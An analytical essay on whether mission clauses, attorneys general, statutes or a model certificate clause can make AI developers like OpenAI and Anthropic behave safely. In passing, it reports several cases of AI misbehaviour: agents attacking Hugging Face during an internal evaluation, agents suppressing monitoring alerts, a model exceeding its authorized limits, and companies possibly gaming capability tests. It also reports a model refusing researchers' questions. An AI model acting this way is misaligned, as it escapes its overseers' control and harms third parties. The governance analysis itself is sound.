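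Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and dismissed the two claims as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to The Decoder (2026). A written order followed on May 20.

Musk said he would appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that he could not immediately do so as of right because the May order did not end the case. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still before the same judge. Musk asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-October she had not entered one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

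The jury's advisory verdict may matter little if an appeal goes ahead. The law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers' decision to accept the verdict.

The verdict does not establish whether OpenAI kept its mission. The January ruling is more useful to future donors because it recognizes that a donor who attaches a specific condition to a gift to an AI charity can sue to enforce it. But other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's decision, and the ruling doesn't help donors who support only the charity's general work. People who never gave money, including almost everyone the mission is supposed to benefit, have no claim of this kind.

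The time limit is a particular problem when a developer changes gradually. A donor may be unable to prove a breach at the first warning sign, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. California's attorney general has longer, generally ten years under section 12596 of the state's Government Code. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed into its for-profit arm. If the ten years began then, he could still challenge that transfer until 2029.

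### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

In a separate lawsuit, a coalition of advocacy organizations accuses Anthropic and other AI developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran's report on Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. Moran doesn't identify the organizations or the other developers, or say which court has the case or which laws the groups rely on.

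The accusation, as Moran describes it, concerns dangerous products, so it falls under general law and doesn't depend on any company having promised to benefit humanity. Advocacy groups would find it much harder to bring a claim based on Anthropic's purpose clause, because Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over the duty to balance.

Anthropic's mission could still matter as evidence. A plaintiff who had to show that Anthropic knew its models might cause a disaster could quote years of public warnings by its founders. Anthropic could answer that it gave those warnings because it takes the danger seriously and works to reduce it. A court would use the mission to assess what Anthropic knew and how carefully it behaved, without enforcing the mission itself.

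### Can attorneys general do this job?

Critics of relying on attorneys general have good reason to worry about staff and expertise. These offices supervise thousands of charities, and few of their lawyers could judge whether a model that is good at hacking could escape a test environment. The MOU lets California charge the nonprofit for experts, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, so it would not require OpenAI to pay for a specialist to examine the Hugging Face attack.

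Political independence is a harder problem. Voters elect both attorneys general, and both states benefit from having OpenAI there. The first numbered commitment in the MOU commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. According to the MOU's introduction, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. An attorney general who has negotiated to keep a company in the state may be reluctant to sue it, especially if the company could threaten to leave.

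Defenders can reply that the attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans without suing anyone. OpenAI told the court in Musk's case that the final restructuring followed "substantial negotiations" with both offices, and that the changes included provisions confirming the nonprofit's control. The company wanted to complete a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a lawsuit by either state could have delayed it, so even a small office had considerable influence.

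That influence is probably weaker now that the restructuring is complete, but it would return if OpenAI needed to change the Class N stock before its planned listing. The notice requirement may also discourage some changes before anyone formally proposes them. This is almost impossible to check, because a plan that executives drop to avoid a dispute with the attorney general leaves no public record.

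The response to the July attack is a better test of routine supervision, but there is little public evidence about it. Iowa's attorney general and counterparts in other states wrote about the attack in August. Not For Private Gain's September review urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to scrutinize OpenAI's disclosures, and recorded no action by either. The two attorneys general may have questioned the company privately in the meetings the MOU allows. California could also demand the PBC's first annual public report, which appears to be overdue. Checking whether OpenAI had published it would require no technical expertise.

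## Do mission clauses change what companies do?

No known study has shown that a mission clause makes an AI developer safer. Directors who already want to put safety first can use a clause to defend that choice, and a public mission may attract employees and board members who share it. But some companies have held models back without having such a clause, and others have abandoned safety promises despite having one. Research on benefit corporations in other industries mostly measures whether they raise money, publish reports and protect their legal status, which is only indirect evidence of how they behave when the mission becomes expensive.

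### How an unenforceable clause could matter

A clause that no court will enforce can still change an argument inside a company. Suppose Larkfield's head of sales tells the directors that they have a duty to the stockholders to release the dangerous model. This would be mostly wrong even at a conventional corporation, because the business judgment rule would protect a decision to delay. But a nervous director might believe it, and a manager who wanted the release could use it as an excuse. If the certificate requires directors to weigh the public's interests, that excuse no longer works, and anyone who wants the release has to defend it on its merits.

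*A Strong First Step* (2026), a legal article on public benefit corporations (PBCs), argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all of a decision's benefits and drawbacks as well as its effect on profit. That is probably true, but the claim covers only boards that already intend to comply.

A mission may have more influence through the people it attracts. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) cites research finding that job applicants often care whether an employer has an ethical purpose as well as a financial one. A safety researcher with two similar offers might choose the company with the mission, and her judgment could affect hundreds of decisions that never reach the board. Anthropic's trustees likewise have a reason to look for directors who take the company's purpose seriously.

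Employees can also quote the mission when they object to something, but they may disagree with the board about what it requires. Fan and Nguyen recount that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they had "undermined our mission and company". According to one account of the dispute, which Altman's side won, some of his opponents had favored the nonprofit mission over his commercial plans, so both sides could appeal to the same mission statement.

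The clearest legal benefit of a mission clause arises in a takeover, because PBC directors can turn down an excellent price from a buyer they consider dangerous. But Dammann points out that if a PBC gives up large profits for its mission, its shares are worth less than they would be to an owner who cared only about money. A hostile buyer could acquire a controlling stake, replace the board, convert the company into a conventional corporation and resell it at a gain. The more profit a company gives up, the more attractive it becomes to such a buyer. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can block such a takeover through their special classes of stock, which therefore protect the companies better than the mission clauses do.

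### Credibility at little cost

Skeptics think a mission clause mainly improves a company's reputation. A promise is a reliable sign of good intentions only if it would burden an insincere company more than a sincere one. To become a Delaware PBC, a company must add two terms to its certificate of incorporation, and its directors gain legal protection in return. A cynical founder can adopt the form as easily as an idealist. Companies can also leave the form easily, so Fisch and Solomon question its value and whether its benefits can survive in a listed company.

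The reputation itself can be valuable. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reported in December 2023 that businesses that had built everything on OpenAI's GPT-4 were looking for a second supplier. Paul Rubillo, who had invested in Anthropic that May, said he sensed "some level of security" in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the trust could not remove the chief executive. Rubillo's reassurance didn't depend on that power, and customers who feared another boardroom crisis may even have preferred that the trust lacked it.

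Some good deeds also cost companies little. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) gives the example of Warby Parker, which donates a pair of eyeglasses for every pair it sells. The donated glasses are a different type from those in its shops, so the policy costs less than it appears to. Warby Parker became a PBC after the paper was written, but it was already donating glasses before then, so the duty to balance can't explain the donations.

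Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. At the offer price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion, which makes this promise harder to dismiss as cheap. The pledge is good evidence of generosity but weaker evidence of caution, because the fund will have more to give away if the share price rises and the pledge doesn't require Anthropic to delay any model.

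### What researchers have measured

The simplest test of a benefit corporation is whether it publishes the report the law requires. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. He searched every page of their websites in July 2014 and wrote to companies that had no website. He contacted them all within a week so that none could hear about the project from the others and rush out a report.

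Twenty-three of the companies were no longer active. Eight of the remaining 100 had a report, whereas Murray had expected 30% to 60% to have one. Excluding the 22 companies that did not reply to him would raise the rate only to about 10%.

Many of these companies were probably tiny, and some may have existed only on paper. One manager said her company was still running a pilot and had no revenue, although the law made no exception for that. Murray also notes that most states set no specific penalty for failing to report. His data are twelve years old and come from the first companies to adopt the legal form, but they show that founders who voluntarily took on a public mission often neglected one of its easiest duties when nobody was likely to enforce it. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission also appears to be late, although it has many more lawyers than those companies did.

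Dorff and colleagues instead studied investors, matching Delaware's list of PBCs with a commercial database of private investments. They found 295 companies that had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. Traditional venture capital firms were the largest group among the investors they could identify, at 45%. The rounds were slightly smaller than those of comparable conventional companies. The researchers concluded that investors tolerate PBC status but treat it as secondary to a company's prospects.

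This is good news for founders who fear that a mission will scare off investors, but less encouraging for anyone who hopes the mission will bind the company. Investors who expected a PBC to sacrifice much of their return would presumably have stayed away or demanded much better terms. Some who did invest may have thought the mission would raise profits, and others may have thought the founders would drop it if it didn't.

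The study also found that the 94 consumer-facing companies had raised an average of about $13.7 million each, compared with $6.6 million for the 191 others. The researchers write that this appears to support the theory of "purpose washing", in which a company adopts a social purpose for publicity while pursuing ordinary profit. Shoppers are the people most likely to be impressed by such a purpose. But the researchers could not rule out a genuine commercial advantage. The gap also depends heavily on Lemonade, an insurer that raised about $480 million and presumably belongs to the consumer group, since it sells to individuals. Without Lemonade, that group's average falls to $8.7 million, and most of the difference disappears.

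Dammann found 19 PBCs whose shares had begun trading publicly by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company that had no business yet. He read their certificates and compared 17 of the companies with 340 conventional Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

| Protection for the mission | Listed PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A supermajority vote to give up PBC status | 4 |
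| Classes of common stock with different voting rights | 9 |
| At least one of those two | 11 |
| Terms that make it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission | 0 |
| Certification by B Lab, for the company or its operating subsidiaries | 12 |
| Supermajority, unequal voting rights or certification | 16 |

Only four of the companies required a supermajority to change the mission, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of their certificates. Their lawyers knew how to make a term hard to remove but did not do it for the mission. The PBCs' boards and environmental and social performance ratings were also essentially indistinguishable from those of conventional companies.

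The two financial differences were that the PBCs paid smaller dividends and had less debt, about 12% of their assets on average, compared with 24% at the conventional companies. A company with less debt has more freedom to spend money on its mission. Dammann calls any explanation conjectural, and the comparison included only 17 PBCs, so he could also have missed real differences in other areas.

Dammann takes a fairly optimistic view of these results. Most law firms that took a PBC public had done it only once, and companies with more experienced lawyers had stronger protections. He infers that PBCs are still experimenting and that legislators should wait before tightening the rules. He also thinks the 16 companies with at least one protection ease the fear that the form is only a publicity device. That count is generous, though, because certification covers a company's past record, and unequal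 voting rights protect the mission only while the people with the extra votes support it.

### How far this applies to AI developers

The listed PBCs in Dammann's comparison had an average market value of about $4.3 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly 350 times as much at its offer price. An eyeglasses company has a business reason to keep its social promises, because it could lose customers who care about them if it doesn't. An AI developer may not have the same incentive, since its customers may be happy with a model that endangers people who have never used it.

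Veeva is a listed PBC that sells software to businesses rather than consumers. It spent eight years as a conventional listed company before converting in 2021, so researchers could compare its conduct before and after. But Veeva is not known to have faced anything like a decision to withhold its most valuable product because it might help someone kill thousands of people.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger protections than most companies in these studies, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors. Neglected paperwork at small benefit corporations does not show that the two developers neglect their missions.

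They do share the problem of measurement. Sarah Kreps told Boston 25 News that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" believe their work is good for humanity, but might not know how to measure a public benefit. Such people could sincerely write a favorable report every year. Stavros Gadinis expects investors' questions to produce more information once a company is listed, and thinks this could be as powerful as the rest of Anthropic's structure. But investors ask the same questions of conventional companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have no mission clause.

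### Two decisions a week apart

Anthropic made two decisions in early 2026 that are hard to attribute to the same clause. One was to adopt a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was the closest thing Anthropic had to a duty to act in a certain way when a specified condition was met, and the company could remove it by rewriting its own policy.

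The other decision was to refuse the Pentagon. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on keeping some contractual limits on the government's use of its models and spoke publicly about its concerns. On March 3, a week after the new policy took effect, the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for his department's contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

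The government had made the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, and cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

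Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, so the company could lose their business as well as the department's. It also reports the appeals court's finding that Anthropic's refusal of a particular contract term had prompted the order. The episode is better evidence than a company's own account of its sacrifices because a court connected the refusal to the loss. The revenue at stake is not known, but investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two months later evidently thought the company could bear losing it.

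The duty to balance allowed Anthropic's directors to refuse the Pentagon's terms because autonomous weapons and surveillance might harm humanity. It also allowed them to drop the pledge to pause, because a careful developer that stops while its rivals continue might leave humanity worse off. But they could also have accepted the Pentagon's terms, reasoning that a democracy needs good AI for its defense, and kept the pledge. An informed and disinterested board would have complied with Delaware law in every case, so the clause can't explain why Anthropic chose as it did.

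The difference in how much Anthropic stood to lose may explain more. By refusing the contract term, Anthropic risked losing one large customer and some of that customer's contractors. A pause could have stopped development of the models that all its customers wanted. The two decisions fit a company that will accept limited losses for its principles but won't risk its position at the frontier. They also fit founders who sincerely think losing that position would be the greater danger.

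Google made a similar pair of decisions without a mission clause requiring its directors to weigh humanity's interests. Protests by thousands of employees had considerable influence on its 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage and to promise not to build AI for weapons. Google removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025.

### Developers with and without a mission clause

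Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are conventional corporations. xAI gave up its PBC status and is now part of SpaceX. Some newer developers have chosen the PBC form, including Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025. Thinking Machines has not been in business long enough to show how it would behave in an expensive conflict between safety and profit.

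Meta, which has no duty to the public, is the most useful comparison from 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. But if the delay happened as he described it, Meta did what supporters of mission clauses hope those clauses will lead companies to do.

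OpenAI, whose directors must ignore stockholders' returns on safety issues, slowed the development or release of its models more than once in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped much more of its work on its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

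Dammann writes that nobody needs a public benefit corporation when serving the public benefit also increases stockholders' wealth. The mission is tested only when the two conflict. Each of the developers' decisions had a possible business reason as well as a safety reason.

| Developer | Duty to a mission | Decision | Business reason that might also explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Must balance it with other interests | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Employees and other customers might have objected if it had agreed |
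| OpenAI | Must consider only the mission on safety issues | Paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Another attack could have led to lawsuits and lost customers |
| Meta | None | Delayed a Muse model | A security failure could have damaged its much larger advertising business |

By September, OpenAI had a particularly strong business reason to shelve the model. State attorneys general had already written about the July attack, and few companies would buy an agent that might ignore the limits they set for it. A conventional board could have made the same decision for the stockholders' sake. But OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and could have used the revenue from a new model, so the decision is at least some evidence that it gave safety real weight.

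OpenAI is not known to have attributed any of these pauses to its certificate, its Charter or the directors' mission-only duty. Anthropic is not known to have said that its purpose clause or its trust decided the dispute with the Pentagon. The best public evidence that a governing document changed a release is Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays. That committee has a specific power over releases, so its record is better evidence for giving a named body such a power than for stating a purpose.

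### Separating the clause from the people

Founders who worry about AI are more likely to write a mission into their company's documents. If their company then behaves cautiously, their own beliefs may explain both the clause and the caution. Ideally, a researcher would compare many similar developers with and without a clause, but only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they differ in almost every other way. xAI changed its legal form, but its owners, products and size have also changed, so comparing its conduct before and after would reveal little about the effect of the form.

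The companies' explanations don't solve this problem, because executives have an obvious reason to attribute a model's delay to principle and to justify a risky release by saying that humanity needs it.

Lawyers may also advise a company against attributing decisions to its governing documents. If OpenAI announced that its certificate had required it to shelve a model, a plaintiff could quote the announcement in a challenge to any later release with similar faults. Calling the decision voluntary is safer, so the lack of public references to the mission clause is only weak evidence that directors ignored it.

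Private records would be more informative. Minutes from before a decision would be good evidence that the clause mattered if they showed that a director had planned to approve a release but changed her vote after a colleague cited the mission-only duty. Musk's lawsuit made Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017 public, and a stockholder's suit or an attorney general's investigation could do the same for a board's discussion of a dangerous model.

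## What would a clause that obliges safe conduct have to say?

The clause would have to state what the company must do, when it must do it, and who can sue if it doesn't. Delaware law already supplies most of the tools for writing such a clause, but no AI developer is known to have one in its certificate of incorporation, so some parts remain untested in court. A legislature can also impose duties without the company's consent, as California did with SB 53, though that law mostly holds developers to rules they write themselves.

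### The parts of the clause

A fact that an outsider can check should trigger the duty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document "isn't much of a commitment" unless it states how sure OpenAI has to be. A test with a numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. The clause should also treat an untested model as dangerous, or the company could avoid the duty by not running the test.

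The clause should require something a judge can order and then check, such as "do not release the model" rather than "put safety first." It should cover testing as well as release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal evaluation.

Someone must decide whether the trigger has occurred. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, but the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board may reverse that decision. A clause meant to bind management should give the decision to someone management can't appoint or dismiss.

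That person needs information before the launch, and the company's own reports may not be enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he noted OpenAI's own statement in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. An outside tester should therefore be able to examine the model and the raw logs.

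The clause also needs an enforcer who has standing to sue and no stake in the profits. Most of the people at risk lack standing, and ordinary stockholders, who have it, could lose money if they won. A charity that holds one share without dividends could sue and would have nothing to gain from a release. The charity should be separate from the tester, because a tester that also had to enforce the clause might avoid findings that would oblige it to sue a company it works with every day.

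The main remedy should be an injunction, since damages would come after the harm. Finally, the clause needs to restrict its own amendment, or the board and a majority of the votes could delete it whenever they wanted to break it. The restriction has to cover mergers too. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would have removed their protections, because their certificate expressly covered changes made by merger.

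### A specimen

Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, could add the following article to its certificate. The Guardian is a charity that must not hold an interest in any AI developer's profits, and the Assessor is an independent testing organization. The Reference Systems are ten well-protected computer networks built for testing.

1. *Trigger.* A model is restricted if a test by the company or the Assessor shows that it can break into two or more Reference Systems without human guidance, or if the Assessor has had less than 30 days to test it.
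2. *Required act.* The company shall keep a restricted model in an isolated environment that the Assessor has approved. It shall not release the model, or let anyone else do so, until the Assessor has had 30 days to test it and certifies that its safeguards stop at least 999 of 1,000 attempts to use it for hacking.
3. *Decision-maker.* The Guardian appoints the Assessor for a single term of six years, at a fee fixed in advance. Only the Court of Chancery may remove the Assessor, and only for misconduct or incapacity.
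4. *Information.* The company shall report any result that meets the trigger to the Assessor and the Guardian within 24 hours, and shall give them access to the model and its safety records on request.
5. *Enforcer.* The Guardian holds the only Class G share, which pays no dividends and cannot be sold. It may sue to enforce this article, and the company shall pay its reasonable costs.
6. *Remedy.* The company accepts that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may order it to halt or withdraw a release.
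7. *Lock.* The company shall not change this article, or escape it through a merger, a conversion or the transfer of a model, without the Guardian's written consent. The Assessor may update the Reference Systems and the numbers once a year, but needs the Guardian's consent to weaken them.

The sample clause covers only hacking. A real clause would need a trigger for each danger its drafters wanted to cover, and engineers would have to choose better numbers than those in the sample.

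### A week before launch

Next Monday, Larkfield plans to launch a model that would bring in $2 billion in its first year. The Assessor has tested it for 30 days and found nothing alarming. This Monday, Larkfield's engineers discover that a final round of training has made the model much better at hacking and able to break into three of the ten Reference Systems.

The model becomes restricted immediately, without a vote. The engineers must move it to an approved environment and report the result by Tuesday. The Assessor repeats the test and then tries to get past the safeguards. They stop only 985 of 1,000 attempts, so the Assessor can't issue a certificate.

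The directors sincerely believe that releasing the model would help companies find security flaws before criminals do, and a rival will soon launch a similar model. If the directors only had a duty to consider the mission, those reasons could justify the release. Under the specimen clause, they may postpone the launch, improve the safeguards, sell an older model or ask the Guardian to agree to an amendment, but they may not release this model.

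If they decide to launch anyway, the Guardian can ask the Court of Chancery on Friday for a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that lasts until a fuller hearing. It would have to show that its claim is plausible, that the launch threatens irreparable harm, and that a delay would harm the company less than a release would harm the Guardian's rights. The judge would need little more than the test result and the launch announcement, and would not have to decide how dangerous AI is.

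The clause would be much less effective if the engineers hid the result, because the Guardian might hear about it only after the launch. A court could make Larkfield withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't recall one users had already downloaded.

The example also shows a drafting mistake in the article. If the final training had produced no alarming result, Larkfield could have argued that the Assessor's 30 days with the earlier version still counted. The article should define each retrained version as a new model, and perhaps allow a shorter test for minor changes.

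OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It had suspected the result for several weeks and had prepared stronger safeguards, so the quick release was not necessarily reckless. But OpenAI decided for itself that those safeguards were good enough, whereas the specimen would have required a certificate from an outsider.

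### What Delaware law allows

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code lets a certificate give some of the board's powers to other people, and OpenAI's mission-only clause on safety relies on it. Section 102(d) lets a term of the certificate depend on an outsider's finding. Together they offer good support for the Assessor's role, but a stockholder could object that an AI developer's board has little left to manage if someone else decides which models the company may sell. A person who exercises a board's power may also take on its duties to stockholders. The article should therefore state that the Assessor certifies facts and does not manage the company.

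The Guardian's share has a good precedent in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families each elected half the board of Giant Food, a supermarket company. To break ties, the company created a single share that elected a fifth director but carried no dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the arrangement.

| Part of the specimen | Main support in Delaware law | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a restricted model | Section 102(b)(1), which allows limits on a company's powers | Its use for AI models |
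| Assessor's certificate | Sections 102(d) and 141(a) | Whether an outside tester can hold a veto over a company's main product |
| Guardian's share | *Lehrman v. Cohen* | Little, as far as the share itself is concerned |
| Guardian's right to sue | A stockholder's right to enforce the certificate | Whether a public benefit corporation could invoke the 2% ownership threshold in section 367 |
| Agreement that a breach causes irreparable harm | *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012) | Whether it works in a certificate, and where the public would suffer most of the harm |
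| Lock on amendment | Section 242 and *Avatex* | Whether it covers every way of moving a model to another company |

In *Martin Marietta*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that barred one building materials company for four months from pursuing a hostile bid for another. The two companies had agreed in advance that a breach of their confidentiality agreements would cause irreparable harm, and the court enforced that term.

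Larkfield could instead make the same promises in a contract with the Guardian under section 122(18). The board could sign it within days, without a stockholder vote. The Guardian would have to be a current or prospective stockholder and give something in return, but the board decides the minimum. The section also allows the contract to require a named person's consent, which suits the Assessor's certificate.

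The main weakness of such a contract is that the certificate outranks it. Investors with enough votes could work with the board to add a contrary term to the certificate, and the Guardian might then be unable to enforce the promise. The directors also keep their fiduciary duties, so if they signed the contract for disloyal reasons, a stockholder could challenge it. Delaware added the section only in 2024, so courts have had little time to interpret it.

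A contract can also give rights to a third-party beneficiary, someone who has not signed it. Larkfield could promise its cloud computing supplier not to release a restricted model, and the contract could state that the Guardian may enforce the promise. Courts ask whether the parties intended to give the third party that right. A named charity should qualify, but "humanity" almost certainly would not. The parties can usually cancel such a promise until the beneficiary accepts it, relies on it or sues, so the contract should rule out cancellation.

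It is much less clear that an outsider could enforce a certificate in this way, because courts treat a certificate as a contract between a company and its stockholders. Giving the Guardian a share avoids the problem. Alternatively, the Guardian could hold a $100 bond, because Section 221 allows a certificate to give bondholders the same voting, inspection and other rights as stockholders.

Exculpation, which protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, would barely weaken the specimen clause, because the Guardian would seek an injunction rather than damages. A drafter could also make directors pay for careless safety decisions, but good candidates might then refuse to serve. Delaware introduced exculpation in 1986, after a court found directors liable for carelessly approving a merger and directors' insurance became harder to buy.

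### Enforcers who don't share in the profits

Denmark has long had companies controlled by industrial foundations, which have no owners. The founder irrevocably gives the foundation a controlling stake in a company, and the foundation's charter sets out what it must do with the stake. Such foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. The Danish Business Authority supervises them, must approve changes to their charters, and can remove foundation directors who neglect their duties. It checks that the foundations obey the law and their charters but doesn't judge their business decisions.

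The results on stability are encouraging. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that these companies performed better financially when the foundation kept more distance from their management. This second finding is a reason for concern about OpenAI, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

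Neither study measured whether a foundation had stopped its company from doing something dangerous. Foundations can be forceful when business is poor. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's sales growth had slowed, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced much of the drug maker's board because it wanted faster changes. This was a commercial dispute, and the public supervisor had no part in settling it.

A closer model for the Guardian's share is the US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a Delaware corporation. The government received this single share, which carries no financial rights, when Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent for certain acts, such as moving its headquarters or closing some plants early. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the government threatened to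 use these powers. A veto over specific acts can evidently work without a lawsuit, at least when the holder is powerful. But a government would be an unpredictable guardian of safety because its priorities change with elections.

Some trust laws require an enforcer. In the Cayman Islands, a STAR trust can exist for a purpose instead of for particular people, and only its appointed enforcer can sue the trustees. A 2019 Oregon law also requires an enforcer for "stewardship trusts" that own businesses. Anthropic could have given a safety organization this role in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is little evidence of how well enforcers perform, because many of these trusts are private and most of those that own operating businesses are recent.

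### Objections

Thresholds go out of date. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks in 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole document. A number fixed in a certificate could soon forbid harmless models or permit dangerous ones, so the specimen fixes the duty and lets the Assessor update the test. Leaving updates to the developer is also risky. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that Astra reached that level before the update.

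A company might also game the test by training a model to fail on the Reference Systems while keeping its hacking ability, or by selling the dangerous part as a separate tool. An Assessor who can vary the tests and examine the model would catch some of this, but probably not all, because the company's engineers will know more about the model than the Assessor does.

Rivals could also abuse the clause. They couldn't sue under the specimen, but they could send the Guardian alarming reports just before a launch, or donate to it in the hope of gaining influence. The Guardian should publish its donors' names and refuse money from AI developers. The Assessor also has to rely on its own tests, so a false report would cause at most a short delay.

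Investors may refuse to fund a company that accepts such a clause. OpenAI said in 2025 that some of its investors had made their funding conditional on changes to its structure. The expected cost may still be modest. Larkfield's model would bring in about $500 million a quarter. If the clause had a 10% chance of delaying the launch by three months, the expected loss would be $50 million in revenue, plus whatever Larkfield lost permanently to competitors. Customers who worry about dangerous models might pay something for the assurance. But these estimates would do little to reassure investors who think three months could decide which company leads the industry.

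The most serious objection is that a company bound by such a clause may lose ground to rivals that aren't. If Larkfield waits while a less careful rival launches, the public faces much the same danger and Larkfield has less money for safety research. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

The clause could make allowances for what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The Guardian could apply the same conditions at Larkfield, which would be safer than leaving the decision to people who want to launch. OpenAI's older promise to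 stop competing with a safer project and help it goes further, but OpenAI decides when that promise applies.

Several developers could also adopt the same clause, each on condition that the others do. They would need advice on competition law, since rivals would be agreeing when to withhold products. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI now wants industry-wide standards, partly so that careful developers aren't put at a disadvantage. A statute could set such standards without relying on every company to volunteer.

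### Statute as the source of the duty

A statute can bind every developer it covers, and investors can't vote to remove it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 13 minutes.

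SB 53 leaves the content of the rules largely to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called that gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

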